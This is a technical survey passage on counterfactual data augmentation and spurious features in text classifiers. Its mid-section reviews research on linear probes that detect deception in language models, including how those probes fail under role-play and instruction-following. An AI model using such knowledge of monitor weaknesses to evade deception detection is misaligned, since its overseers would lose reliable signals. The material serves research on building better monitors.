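Take an edited text whose new label is $y$. Its spurious features started out around $-y\mu_s$, and the edit adds $2ry\mu_s$, so they end up around $(2r-1)y\mu_s$. In the seeds with label $y$, they are around $y\mu_s$. Averaging over equal numbers of both gives

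$$E[x_s y] = r\mu_s, \qquad E[x_r x_s^\top] = r\mu_r\mu_s^\top, \qquad E[x_s x_s^\top] = I + (1-2r+2r^2)\mu_s\mu_s^\top.$$

Now try weights of the form $w = (a\mu_r, b\mu_s)$. The least-squares condition $E[xx^\top]w = E[xy]$ becomes

$$2a + rb = 1, \qquad ra + (2-2r+2r^2)\,b = r,$$

and the solution is

$$a = \frac{2-2r+r^2}{4-4r+3r^2}, \qquad b = \frac{r}{4-4r+3r^2}.$$

The table adds the accuracy on test texts in which the spurious features have the same link to the label as in the seeds, no link, or the reverse link:

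| Leakage $r$ | Weight on $\mu_r$ | Weight on $\mu_s$ | Same link | No link | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 0.490 | 0.078 | 87% | 84% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.182 | 90% | 82% | 71% |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 92% | 76% | 50% |

Small amounts of leakage do little harm here. Even at $r = 0.5$, the classifier does much better on the reversed texts than one trained without pairs, which scores 50%. At $r = 1$ the edits do not help, because an edited text looks just like an ordinary text of the other class. Accuracy on the original source rises with leakage, so anyone choosing between edits by an ordinary test would pick the leakiest ones.

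Leakage can also create a shortcut that the seeds didn't contain. Suppose that polite and rude seeds are equally long on average, but that each edit changes length by half the difference between the classes in the example above. The weights are then 0.455 and 0.182, the same as for $r = 0.5$. Only the edited texts now link length to the label, whereas only the seeds did at $r = 0.5$, but the weights match because pooled training treats seeds and edited texts alike.

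### Losses that compare the two texts

Gradient supervision, the method from Teney and colleagues that aligns the classifier's gradient with the difference between the two texts, makes leakage worse in this model. The difference, taken from the negative to the positive text, is $(2\mu_r, 2r\mu_s)$. Perfect alignment therefore gives the spurious features $r$ times as much weight as the robust ones. Pooled training gives them less:

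| Leakage $r$ | Relative weight, pooled | Relative weight, aligned | Accuracy if reversed, pooled | Accuracy if reversed, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 80% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 71% | 67% |

This happens because subtracting one text from the other cancels whatever they share. If an edit moves the genre a quarter of the way, the three quarters that stayed the same are evidence that genre doesn't determine the label. Pooled training uses that evidence, but subtraction removes it and leaves only the quarter that changed. Contrastive losses carry a similar risk, since a network can separate a seed from its edited version using any difference between them, including length.

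Label-preserving pairs can cause the opposite error. Suppose that changing a panned film from horror to romance also softens the criticism, moving the opinion words a quarter of the way toward praise. The label stays negative, and a strong penalty on different outputs pushes the classifier to score both versions equally. A linear classifier that still uses the opinion words can only do this by giving the genre words a negative weight, a quarter the size of the weight on the opinion words. It then gives reviews of romance films lower scores to offset the milder wording.

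### Editors who assume the likeliest reading

An edit can also fail by showing only one of the ways in which an attribute might appear. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, illustrate this with a classifier that predicts whether a product review is helpful. It should ignore whether the reviewer liked the product. In their example, 90% of reviewers are sincere and 10% are sarcastic, and half of each group likes the product. Tone depends on both:

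| | Likes the product | Dislikes the product |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere reviewer | Positive tone | Negative tone |
| Sarcastic reviewer | Neutral tone | Positive tone |

An editor has to reverse the sentiment of a review with a positive tone. The reviewer is 90% likely to be sincere, so the editor assumes sincerity and writes a version with a negative tone. But if the reviewer was sarcastic, the right counterfactual has a neutral tone. The pair teaches the classifier to treat positive and negative tone alike, but nothing teaches it to treat neutral tone the same way.

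Mouli and colleagues call an editor of this kind, whether a person or a program, a *context-guessing machine*. They prove that its edits don't always make a classifier invariant. It produces only variants that invariance has to cover, but it may miss some of them.

How much is missing in their example depends on the seed reviews. A neutral tone can only come from a sarcastic reviewer who likes the product, so an editor given such a review would read it correctly and write a version with a positive tone. The other pairs connect positive to negative tone, so adding this pair would supply what is missing. But only 5% of the reviews have a neutral tone, so a small training set might contain few of them or none. Mouli and colleagues did not train a classifier to measure the harm.

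Their remedy is to draw a reading at random, in proportion to how likely it is given the text, or to list all the likely readings and write an edit for each, rather than guess. Human editors would receive the reading along with the review, for example as an instruction to assume that the reviewer is sarcastic. With random draws, about one in ten reviews with a positive tone would get that instruction.

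### Changing one opinion and keeping the others

A sentence often contains several opinions. "The battery lasts all day, but the screen is dull" is positive about the battery and negative about the screen. *Aspect-based sentiment analysis* assigns a separate label to each of these aspects. Changing "lasts all day" to "drains quickly" reverses the opinion of the battery but should leave the opinion of the screen unchanged.

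*Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen, 2026) presents CAVE-ABSA, an editing pipeline for this task. It first finds the words that express the opinion to be changed, using their distance from the aspect and grammatical connection to it. A language model rewrites only those words, and a repair step corrects the grammar. A program then compares the meaning of the rest of the sentence before and after the edit, using graphs of how its concepts relate.

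Finally, a filter checks that the target opinion has changed, that the other opinions haven't, and that the edit is small, fluent and free of contradictions. For the other opinions, the filter uses a classifier's average probability for their original labels:

$$P_{\text{keep}}(x') = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{a_j \neq a^*} p(y_j \mid x', a_j),$$

where $m$ is the number of aspects, $a^*$ is the target, and $y_j$ is the original label of aspect $a_j$. An average can hide a failure. If the classifier gives probabilities of 0.98, 0.98 and 0.20 for three other aspects, the score is still 0.72, although one opinion has probably changed.

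The results below cover the edits that each method kept:

| Method | Target opinion reversed | Other opinions unchanged | Contradictory | Share of edits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing words from a list | 76.4% | 61.8% | 46.7% | 41.8% |
| Prompting alone | 84.8% | 64.2% | 14.6% | 52.7% |
| CAVE-ABSA | 92.4% | 91.1% | 4.6% | 68.9% |
| CAVE-ABSA without the check on other opinions | 94.1% | 69.6% | 8.4% | 72.8% |

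With prompting alone, more than a third of the edits that were kept also changed some other opinion. When Rafiuddin and colleagues replaced their aspect-level classifier with one that checks the sentiment of the whole sentence, only 74.8% of the edits left the other opinions unchanged. One faulty edit turned "It is easy to use and has a good display" into "It is a bad laptop and has a good display", which is negative about the laptop but no longer mentions ease of use.

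However, the last two rows of the table are inconsistent. Of every 100 edits, the version without the check kept 72.8, and about 51 of those left the other opinions unchanged. Adding the check can only remove edits, so the full version should have kept at most about 51 such edits, but it kept about 63. Something besides the filter must have differed between the two runs, so the benefit of the check itself is uncertain.

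Training on the edits raised a classifier's accuracy from 87.2% to 88.4% on ordinary test sentences and from 62.8% to 74.6% on edited pairs. A classifier trained on edits from prompting alone reached 68.7% on edited pairs, which suggests cleaner edits make better training data. But the paper's robustness tests use edits from CAVE-ABSA, so they favor a classifier trained on edits from the same source.

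### Lie detectors that react to role-play

Researchers also use paired data to train lie detectors for language models. The detector is usually a *probe*, a linear classifier applied to the model's internal activations instead of its text. In a common design, both texts in a pair contain the same true statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal", cut off before the end. One text instructs the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other instructs it to pretend to be a deceptive person. The probe learns to tell the two apart.

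The probe is applied to identical words, so it can't rely on differences in wording. But the instructions may change more than the intention to deceive. For example, telling the model to play a deceptive character may put it in a state similar to the one in which it writes fiction.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a standard probe of this kind flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. They trained 2,000 probes on the language model Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer of the network and the words examined. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance and the facts 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

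They then tested probes on ten collections of honest and deceptive responses and measured AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen deceptive response above a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5. The standard probe averaged 0.689, and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Picking the best probe for each collection gave 0.797, but this choice was made using the test results.

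The standard probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, on one collection in which models face pressure to lie about facts they know. In an example of such a scenario, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and the standard probe flagged its truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe responds to the model telling the truth when its role calls for a lie. A probe trained with instructions about overt lies classified the answer correctly.

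They conclude that probes detect intent and not content, based on the importance of the instructions. The finding fits another explanation equally well. Only the instructions differ within a pair, so they determine everything the probe can learn, whether that is intent or something entangled with it.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five probes with the same pair design on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Four of the five scored above 0.95 on a test that also used identical answers under different instructions. On role-playing scenarios, where only the answers differed, the best score was 0.706. Model size may account for part of this drop, because an earlier probe on a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.964 on the same scenarios.

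Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested entanglement most directly in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three language models answer 1,486 yes-or-no questions, first as a helpful assistant and then in one of 15 roles with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a wizard or a medieval physician. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the model's answer as an assistant.

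In these data, every false answer follows a role-play instruction and no true answer does, so a probe can succeed by detecting role-play. The researchers therefore also placed the true and false answers after the same role-play instruction. For example, the flat-earther gives the correct answer in one text and the false one in the other.

A further test separated truth from obedience. The model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B, where a score of 1 means that a probe always ranked true answers as more truthful than false ones:

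| What the probe trained on | Different instructions | Same role-play instruction | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same facts, honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |

The first two probes did worse than guessing once the instruction no longer revealed the label. The other two did well on role-play, but all four almost always ranked the wrong answer that followed the instruction as more truthful. Language models usually tell the truth and usually follow instructions, so truthfulness and instruction-following are correlated even in training data made of plain facts.

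### Adding the missing combinations

The direct remedy for entanglement is to add texts that break the usual link between the attributes, like the short polite request. If edits leak completely in the linear model, giving 10% of the training texts the spurious features of the opposite class raises accuracy on texts with the reversed link from 50% to 64%. Giving 25% of them those features raises it to 75%.

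If making a request polite also makes it longer, an editor can then shorten the polite version, or lengthen the rude one without softening it.

von Klinski and colleagues used this remedy to separate truth from obedience. They asked factual questions, such as whether oxygen has the symbol O, and instructed the model to answer "No" regardless. They then trained a probe on both possible answers, labeled by whether they were true. In each of these pairs, the true answer disobeys the instruction and the false one obeys it.

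Adding such pairs to the training data of the probe trained on true and false statements raised its score on the obedience test from 0.105 to 1.000. Its score under the shared role-play instruction rose from 0.885 to 0.975, although the new pairs contained no role-play. The second gain is stronger evidence because the obedience test closely resembles the new pairs.

But researchers can only separate attributes they have thought of. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.99 on the obedience test and on two similar tests, one for how probable an answer is and one for whether the answer matches a character's private belief. Yet it scored only 0.171 under the shared role-play instruction. Some other entangled attribute must be responsible, and nobody has identified it.

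The share of separating texts also affects how to interpret a test score. Bajwa and Poesio trained probes to detect *sycophancy*, here meaning agreement with a user's false claim. To separate sycophancy from plain agreement, they included honest replies that agree with a true claim, which made up 29% of the honest examples. A probe that detects only agreement would rank sycophantic replies above the other 71% and tie on these 29%, for an AUROC of $0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855$. Their best probe scored 0.976 on the kinds of claim it was trained on, so it had learned more than agreement. It scored 0.879 on arithmetic claims, which is little better than detecting only agreement if that set has a similar share of honest agreement. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not compare the two kinds of agreement directly.

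Srivastava and colleagues add tied pairs of irrelevant answers for reward models, and these pairs also supply missing combinations. This is only a partial fix because a flexible model could ignore bullet points in irrelevant answers and still reward them in relevant ones.

### Repeating the edits

Plyler and Chi try to reduce leakage by repeating the procedure. Suppose the label is whether a reviewer likes a beer's smell, and reviewers who like the smell usually like the taste too. One review reads "This beer smells great. It tastes fantastic." A program called a selector picks the sentence that best predicts the label. Another program replaces it with a sentence selected from a review with the opposite label.

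If the selector wrongly picks the sentence about taste, the edited review may read "This beer smells great. It tastes terrible", with a negative label for smell. Such a pair strengthens the link between taste and the label. A nonsensical result like "This beer smells great. It smells terrible" does less harm, because it doesn't tie bad taste to the negative label. To reduce harmful replacements, the program only inserts sentences from reviews that it classified correctly with high confidence.

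Even with errors, the edits can weaken the label's link to taste more than its link to smell. A new selector trained on the combined data should then make fewer mistakes and produce better edits for the next round. In a simplified model, Plyler and Chi prove that the error rate keeps falling if there is enough data and the first error rate is below a threshold. Above the threshold, the error rate rises instead, and the edits end up removing the target signal. If smell and taste predict the label equally well, the first selector is wrong half the time, and the process does not favor smell over taste.

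Repetition therefore can't overcome the limit on what training can recover. It amplifies whatever advantage the target attribute already has in the data.

The measure in their experiments was the share of selected sentences that human annotators had also marked as relevant, averaged over three runs:

| Target aspect | No edits | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: smell | 56.0% | 77.8% | 93.6% |
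| Beer: appearance | 47.5% | 62.9% | 66.6% |
| Beer: palatability | 23.1% | 24.7% | 37.6% |
| Hotel: location | 71.0% | 84.7% | 88.0% |
| Hotel: service | 66.8% | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 55.8% | 53.9% | 56.0% |

The averages improved on every aspect, but by only 0.2 points for cleanliness. For palatability, the first selector was wrong more than three quarters of the time. Selection remained wrong in most cases, and results varied widely between runs, which is consistent with a threshold. Every run finished within five rounds, and each round requires training new selectors. These figures measure which sentences the selector uses, not how well it would classify reviews from another source.

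### Filtering out the pairs that leak

Another option is to make more edits than needed and discard those that leak too much. In the linear model, a filter that cuts $r$ from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the relative weight of the spurious features from 0.40 to 0.16. This works only if some edits leak less than others. If making a request polite always added eight words, for example, filtering would not reduce the leakage.

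*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes such a filter for edits to gendered wording. Claude Sonnet judges each rewrite, and a program then checks, among other things, that the gender markers match the requested edit and that the rewrite is 0.75 to 1.30 times as long as the original.

Limiting how much each text's length can change still allows a consistent bias. For example, editors might always lengthen a request from 100 to 125 words to make it polite, and shorten it from 125 to 100 to make it rude. The length ratios are 1.25 and 0.80, so every edit is within the limit, but the polite version is longer in every pair.

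The linear model suggests a better criterion, that changes to the spurious features should cancel out across pairs. If some edits move these features toward the other class and others move them equally far away from it, the average of $r$ is zero, and so is the weight on the spurious features, even though every pair leaks. A team that can't make a request polite without changing its length could therefore keep as many pairs in which the polite version is longer as pairs in which it is shorter, with length changes of matching size.

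## Choosing between pairs and other remedies

Pairs are one of several ways to make a classifier rely less on a spurious feature. Most of the others keep the texts unchanged and alter how the classifier trains on them, so nobody has to write or check an edit. However, someone usually has to name the spurious feature in advance, which label-changing pairs don't require.

### The main alternatives

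*Reweighting* gives more influence to the training texts that go against the spurious correlation. A text with label $y$ and attribute $c$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{P(y)\,P(c)}{P(y,c)},$$

which is the share of such texts there would be if label and attribute were unrelated, divided by their actual share. Suppose half of a set of reviews are about horror films and half about romances, and 95% follow the link from horror to negative and from romance to positive. Those reviews get a weight of 0.53 and the exceptions a weight of 10. A related method, *Group DRO*, sorts the texts into groups by label and attribute and minimizes the loss of the worst group. It needs the attribute's value for every training text, as *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes. Group methods also cope badly with several spurious attributes at once,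 a limit that *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) attributes to shrinking groups. Ten yes-or-no attributes and two labels already make 2,048 groups.

*Last-layer retraining* freezes the earlier layers of a neural classifier and retrains only the last, which is a linear classifier over the features the earlier layers compute. The retraining uses a small set with equally many texts from each group. This takes less compute than retraining the whole network and needs attribute labels only for the small set, but it can work only if the earlier layers already represent the robust features well enough.

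Another approach first trains a deliberately biased, weak model that can use only suspect features, such as word overlap. While the main model trains, its probabilities are multiplied by the weak model's, and the weak model is dropped afterwards. Suppose the main model is undecided between two labels. If the weak model gives the correct label 95%, the combined loss is only 0.05, and the main model learns little from that text. If the weak model gives the correct label 5%, the loss is 3.0. Training therefore concentrates on the texts where the shortcut fails. The method needs either a list of suspect features or a weak model that picks up the shortcuts by itself.

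Another remedy is to erase the spurious feature from the trained network. A program uses texts with and without the feature to find the directions in the network's internal representation that encode it, then removes them. This requires labels for the feature, and it removes useful information when the same directions also help predict the correct label.

Finally, one can collect more data. This doesn't require a list of suspect features, but the new texts must come from a source where the spurious correlation is weaker. Superficial changes to existing texts have little effect. In tests by Jin and colleagues, randomly changing words, or translating texts into another language and back, changed BERT's accuracy by between −1.8 and +1.5 points on four datasets. When there are no more real examples to collect, Khashabi and colleagues suggest editing existing ones, because edited and new questions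 gave similar results.

### The best method depends on the task

In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava compared several of these methods on classifiers whose shortcuts they had diagnosed with UNMASK. The code that detects each pattern also sorted the training texts into groups, so nobody had to assign the groups by hand. For toxicity, the table gives worst-group accuracy over 16 combinations of label and demographic group. For NLI, it gives accuracy on HANS, where a classifier that always predicts "entailment" would score 50%.

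| Training | Toxicity, BERT | Toxicity, RoBERTa | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.0% | 55.7% | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| Balanced groups, last layer only | 71.8% | 72.1% | – | – |
| Balanced groups, whole network | 67.0% | 71.8% | 56.8% | 76.7% |
| Biased model | 66.0% | 64.9% | 63.8% | 78.0% |
| Biased model with group weights | 64.7% | 61.8% | 65.0% | 78.6% |
| Erased directions | 65.4% | 64.6% | 57.3% | 71.6% |

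Last-layer retraining worked best for toxicity. It raised BERT's worst-group accuracy by almost 13 points, to slightly above the 70.1% that an earlier study reached with hand-labeled groups. Average accuracy fell by only 1.6 points.

On NLI, the same method lowered BERT's accuracy by 3.4 points on ordinary MNLI examples, and from 62.1% to 37.9% on the worst combination of label and negation. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that BERT's earlier layers already separate toxic from harmless comments well, whereas the NLI shortcuts are spread across three labels in a way the last layer can't correct.

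The biased model with group weights did best on HANS, with a gain of 12.6 points for BERT. BERT's accuracy on the non-entailment examples rose from about 5% to 37%, so it still got most of them wrong. RoBERTa, which started much higher, gained only four points. Erasing directions lowered BERT's score on MNLI by about 15 points.

Ravuru and Srivastava used their edits to find the shortcuts and measure reliance on them. They didn't train on the edited texts, partly because such texts can introduce patterns of their own. Their results therefore don't show how training on pairs compares with the other methods.

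After last-layer retraining, removing a pattern from a text changed BERT's probabilities 62% less than before. With the biased model, the reduction was 52%. These figures appear to come from NLI, where last-layer retraining made the classifier worse and the biased model made it better, so a classifier can rely less on a shortcut without learning anything better to replace it.

### Edits guided by causal structure

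Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) compared edited data with other remedies in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*. One of their tasks was to identify medical conditions in hospital notes. Patients with certain conditions tend to see certain caregivers, so a classifier can learn a caregiver's writing style instead of the signs of the condition. To prevent this, they used a kind of label-preserving pair, adding a version of each note as another caregiver would have written it, with the same diagnosis.

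Simply imitating a caregiver's notes can go wrong. Suppose one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it. A language model may take this for a matter of style and add a false reading to another patient's note. Feder and colleagues therefore use other hospital data, such as medications and lab results, to separate the caregiver's style from the patient's condition:

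1. Take patient A, whose last progress note and discharge summary have the same author.
2. Find patient B, who has similar medications and lab results and the same first caregiver, but whose discharge summary is by someone else.
3. Turn all the notes into vectors, and add the change in B's notes to A's progress note:

$$\hat{x}_A = x_A^{\text{progress}} + \left(x_B^{\text{discharge}} - x_B^{\text{progress}}\right).$$

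The result estimates how the second caregiver would have summarized A's case. It is a list of numbers, so nobody can read it to check whether the diagnosis still fits.

The method depends on three assumptions. Among patients with the same recorded data, the choice of caregiver must be unrelated to what any caregiver would write about them. This assumption fails if one doctor gets the patients who look frail and the records don't mention frailty. A change of caregiver must also affect A's notes in the same way as B's. Each caregiver must also see some patients of every kind, because a doctor who treats only heart patients provides no matches for other patients.

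Feder and colleagues trained a medical version of BERT on notes from MIMIC-III, a large hospital dataset, and tested it on notes from elsewhere. Compared with ordinary training, their edits raised precision by more than seven points and recall by more than eight. Reweighting, Group DRO and two other methods that enforce invariance also helped, but less. The study had a better control than most because it also tested extra notes that a language model wrote without any matching. Those notes helped less than any of the other remedies, so extra text alone doesn't explain the gain.

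They also tested restaurant reviews, using a linear classifier. In one version of the data, they created a correlation of 0.72 between the rating and whether the review mentioned food:

| Training | Original data | Data with the spurious link |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85% | 64% |
| Reweighting | 84% | 68% |
| Extra reviews from a language model | 80% | 62% |
| Edits guided by causal structure | 84% | 75% |

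Here the edits gained 11 points and reweighting gained 4. But the edits required separate ratings for food and a language model to rewrite the reviews, while reweighting required only a record of which reviews mentioned food.

Reweighting suffers from a shortage of exceptions. In the example with two genres, let $s$ be the share of reviews that follow the link. The average squared weight is then $1/(4s(1-s))$, and by a standard approximation, $n$ reweighted reviews are worth about

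$$4s(1-s)\,n$$

reviews from a balanced source. At $s = 0.95$, 10,000 reviews are worth 1,900, because the classifier has to learn mostly from the 500 exceptions. Accurate edits avoid this loss by showing every text with each value of the attribute. Inaccurate ones lose some of the advantage, but in simulations by Feder and colleagues, the edits had to be very inaccurate before reweighting became the better choice.

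No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared training on pairs with these methods for text classifiers at equal cost. For images, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that Group DRO usually beat last-layer retraining but gained less than CFKD, which generates edited images and trains on them. This is only weak evidence in favor of pairs for text, because images are a different problem and an editor can easily change a text's meaning by accident.

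### Classifiers built on large language models

Many teams now label text by prompting a large language model or fine-tuning one on their own data, instead of training a small classifier. Spurious features can affect these large models too.

In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) prompted Llama 3.1 8B to decide which of 16 conditions hospital patients had. Gender is irrelevant to diagnosing any of them, yet swapping one gender word changed between 9.7% and 53.5% of the answers, depending on the condition. The clinical note stayed the same, so some answers may have changed because the new word contradicted a pronoun in the note.

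Telling the model to ignore irrelevant details did not solve the problem. Based on the published rates, the model started with about 14,700 correct answers and 2,200 wrong ones. Telling it to rely only on clinical findings fixed about 290 errors and introduced about 410 new ones. Step-by-step reasoning fixed about 790 and introduced 7,000, though some of the new errors may be responses without a recognizable answer, which counted as wrong.

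Sakib and colleagues' method tracks how the model's preference between "yes" and "no" changes from layer to layer, and uses this to decide whether to adjust the answer. It fixed about 390 errors and introduced 190. For hypertension, the share of answers that changed with gender fell from 53.5% to a still high 38.0%. Two other methods used counterfactual pairs to find a correction to the model's internal activations. Their net gains were only 3 and 19 answers, compared with 146 for Sakib and colleagues' method on the same notes. Neither trained the model on the pairs, so these results provide little evidence about how well counterfactual data augmentation works.

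Fine-tuning can teach a large model new shortcuts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on restaurant reviews in which every mention of ambiance came with a high rating and all other reviews had low or middling ones. The model's accuracy fell on test reviews where this pattern was reversed. Most of the loss disappeared when the training prompts included an instruction to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance and the test prompts did not. A plausible explanation is that the instruction already produces the pattern, so training does less to build it into the model's normal behavior.

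This remedy takes little effort, but it requires knowing what the shortcut is. Specific instructions worked better than vague ones, and an instruction about an unrelated concept, such as shoe size, worked much worse. Reweighting could not have helped, because the training data contained no low-rated reviews that mentioned ambiance. Pairs could have supplied such reviews, but the experiment didn't use pairs.

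The effect of spurious training data on large models also varies. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on question answering, arithmetic and instruction following. They planted a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. More spurious examples often lowered accuracy, but in some arithmetic tests accuracy stayed the same or rose. The larger models may have been more robust, but the evidence was inconclusive.

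All these models are weak by late-2026 standards. For a common task such as sentiment analysis, prompting a current model may be easier than repairing a small classifier. DeepSeek Flash, for example, did well on both original and edited film reviews in Wang and Song's tests. A small classifier still makes sense when an organization has millions of texts to label or can't let the texts leave its computers. A team that prompts a large model can still use a few hundred pairs to test it.

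### A worked choice for a fixed budget

Suppose a team has 10,000 film reviews, half about horror films and half about romances, with equally many positive and negative verdicts. It wants a classifier for a new website where genre and verdict are unrelated. The website has published only 1,000 reviews, and the budget is $1,150.

The first $150 should go to labeling those 1,000 reviews, at 15 cents each, the rate Kaushik and colleagues paid for a check. Without this test set, the team can't tell whether any remedy has worked. If the new website had many more reviews, labeling those and training on them would probably be the best use of the remaining money.

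Here are three ways to spend the remaining $1,000:

- **Reweighting.** People label the genre of each review for 15 cents, which covers 6,667 reviews.
- **Pairs written by a language model.** Each edit costs a tenth of a cent, and a person checks it for 15 cents. That pays for about 6,620 edits. If 85% pass the check, the team gets 5,630 pairs.
- **Pairs written by people.** An edit and a check cost 80 cents together, which buys 1,250 pairs.

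We can compare the options by how many reviews from a balanced source each is equivalent to. For reweighting, this number is $4s(1-s)$ times 6,667. A pair contains two texts, but the edited one repeats most of its seed, so counting each pair as one review is cautious.

| Share of reviews that follow the link | Reweighting is worth |
|---|---|
| 70% | 5,600 balanced reviews |
| 80% | 4,270 |
| 90% | 2,400 |
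| 95% | 1,270 |
| 98% | 520 |

The language model's 5,630 pairs work about as well as reweighting when 70% of the reviews follow the link, and better when more of them do. The 1,250 human pairs become competitive with reweighting only when about 95% of the reviews follow the link.

These thresholds depend on the assumptions. If only 60% of the model's edits pass, as with the CORE edits described earlier, the first threshold rises from 70% to about 82%. If a film database already lists the genres, the team can reweight all 10,000 reviews for free. The threshold is then about 83%, and the team should try reweighting before paying for any edits.

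The calculation also holds only if genre is the only problem and the edits are clean and varied. If the team doesn't know which features are spurious, reweighting by genre may miss the important one, which is a reason to prefer label-changing pairs. If the edits leak or all follow the same pattern, the pairs will help less than expected for their number. The team can limit this risk by buying the first 1,000 pairs, training on them, and comparing the result with the reweighted classifier on the 1,000 test reviews, which is enough to detect a difference of about three points. If the classifier trained on pairs is no better, the remaining money is better spent on something else.
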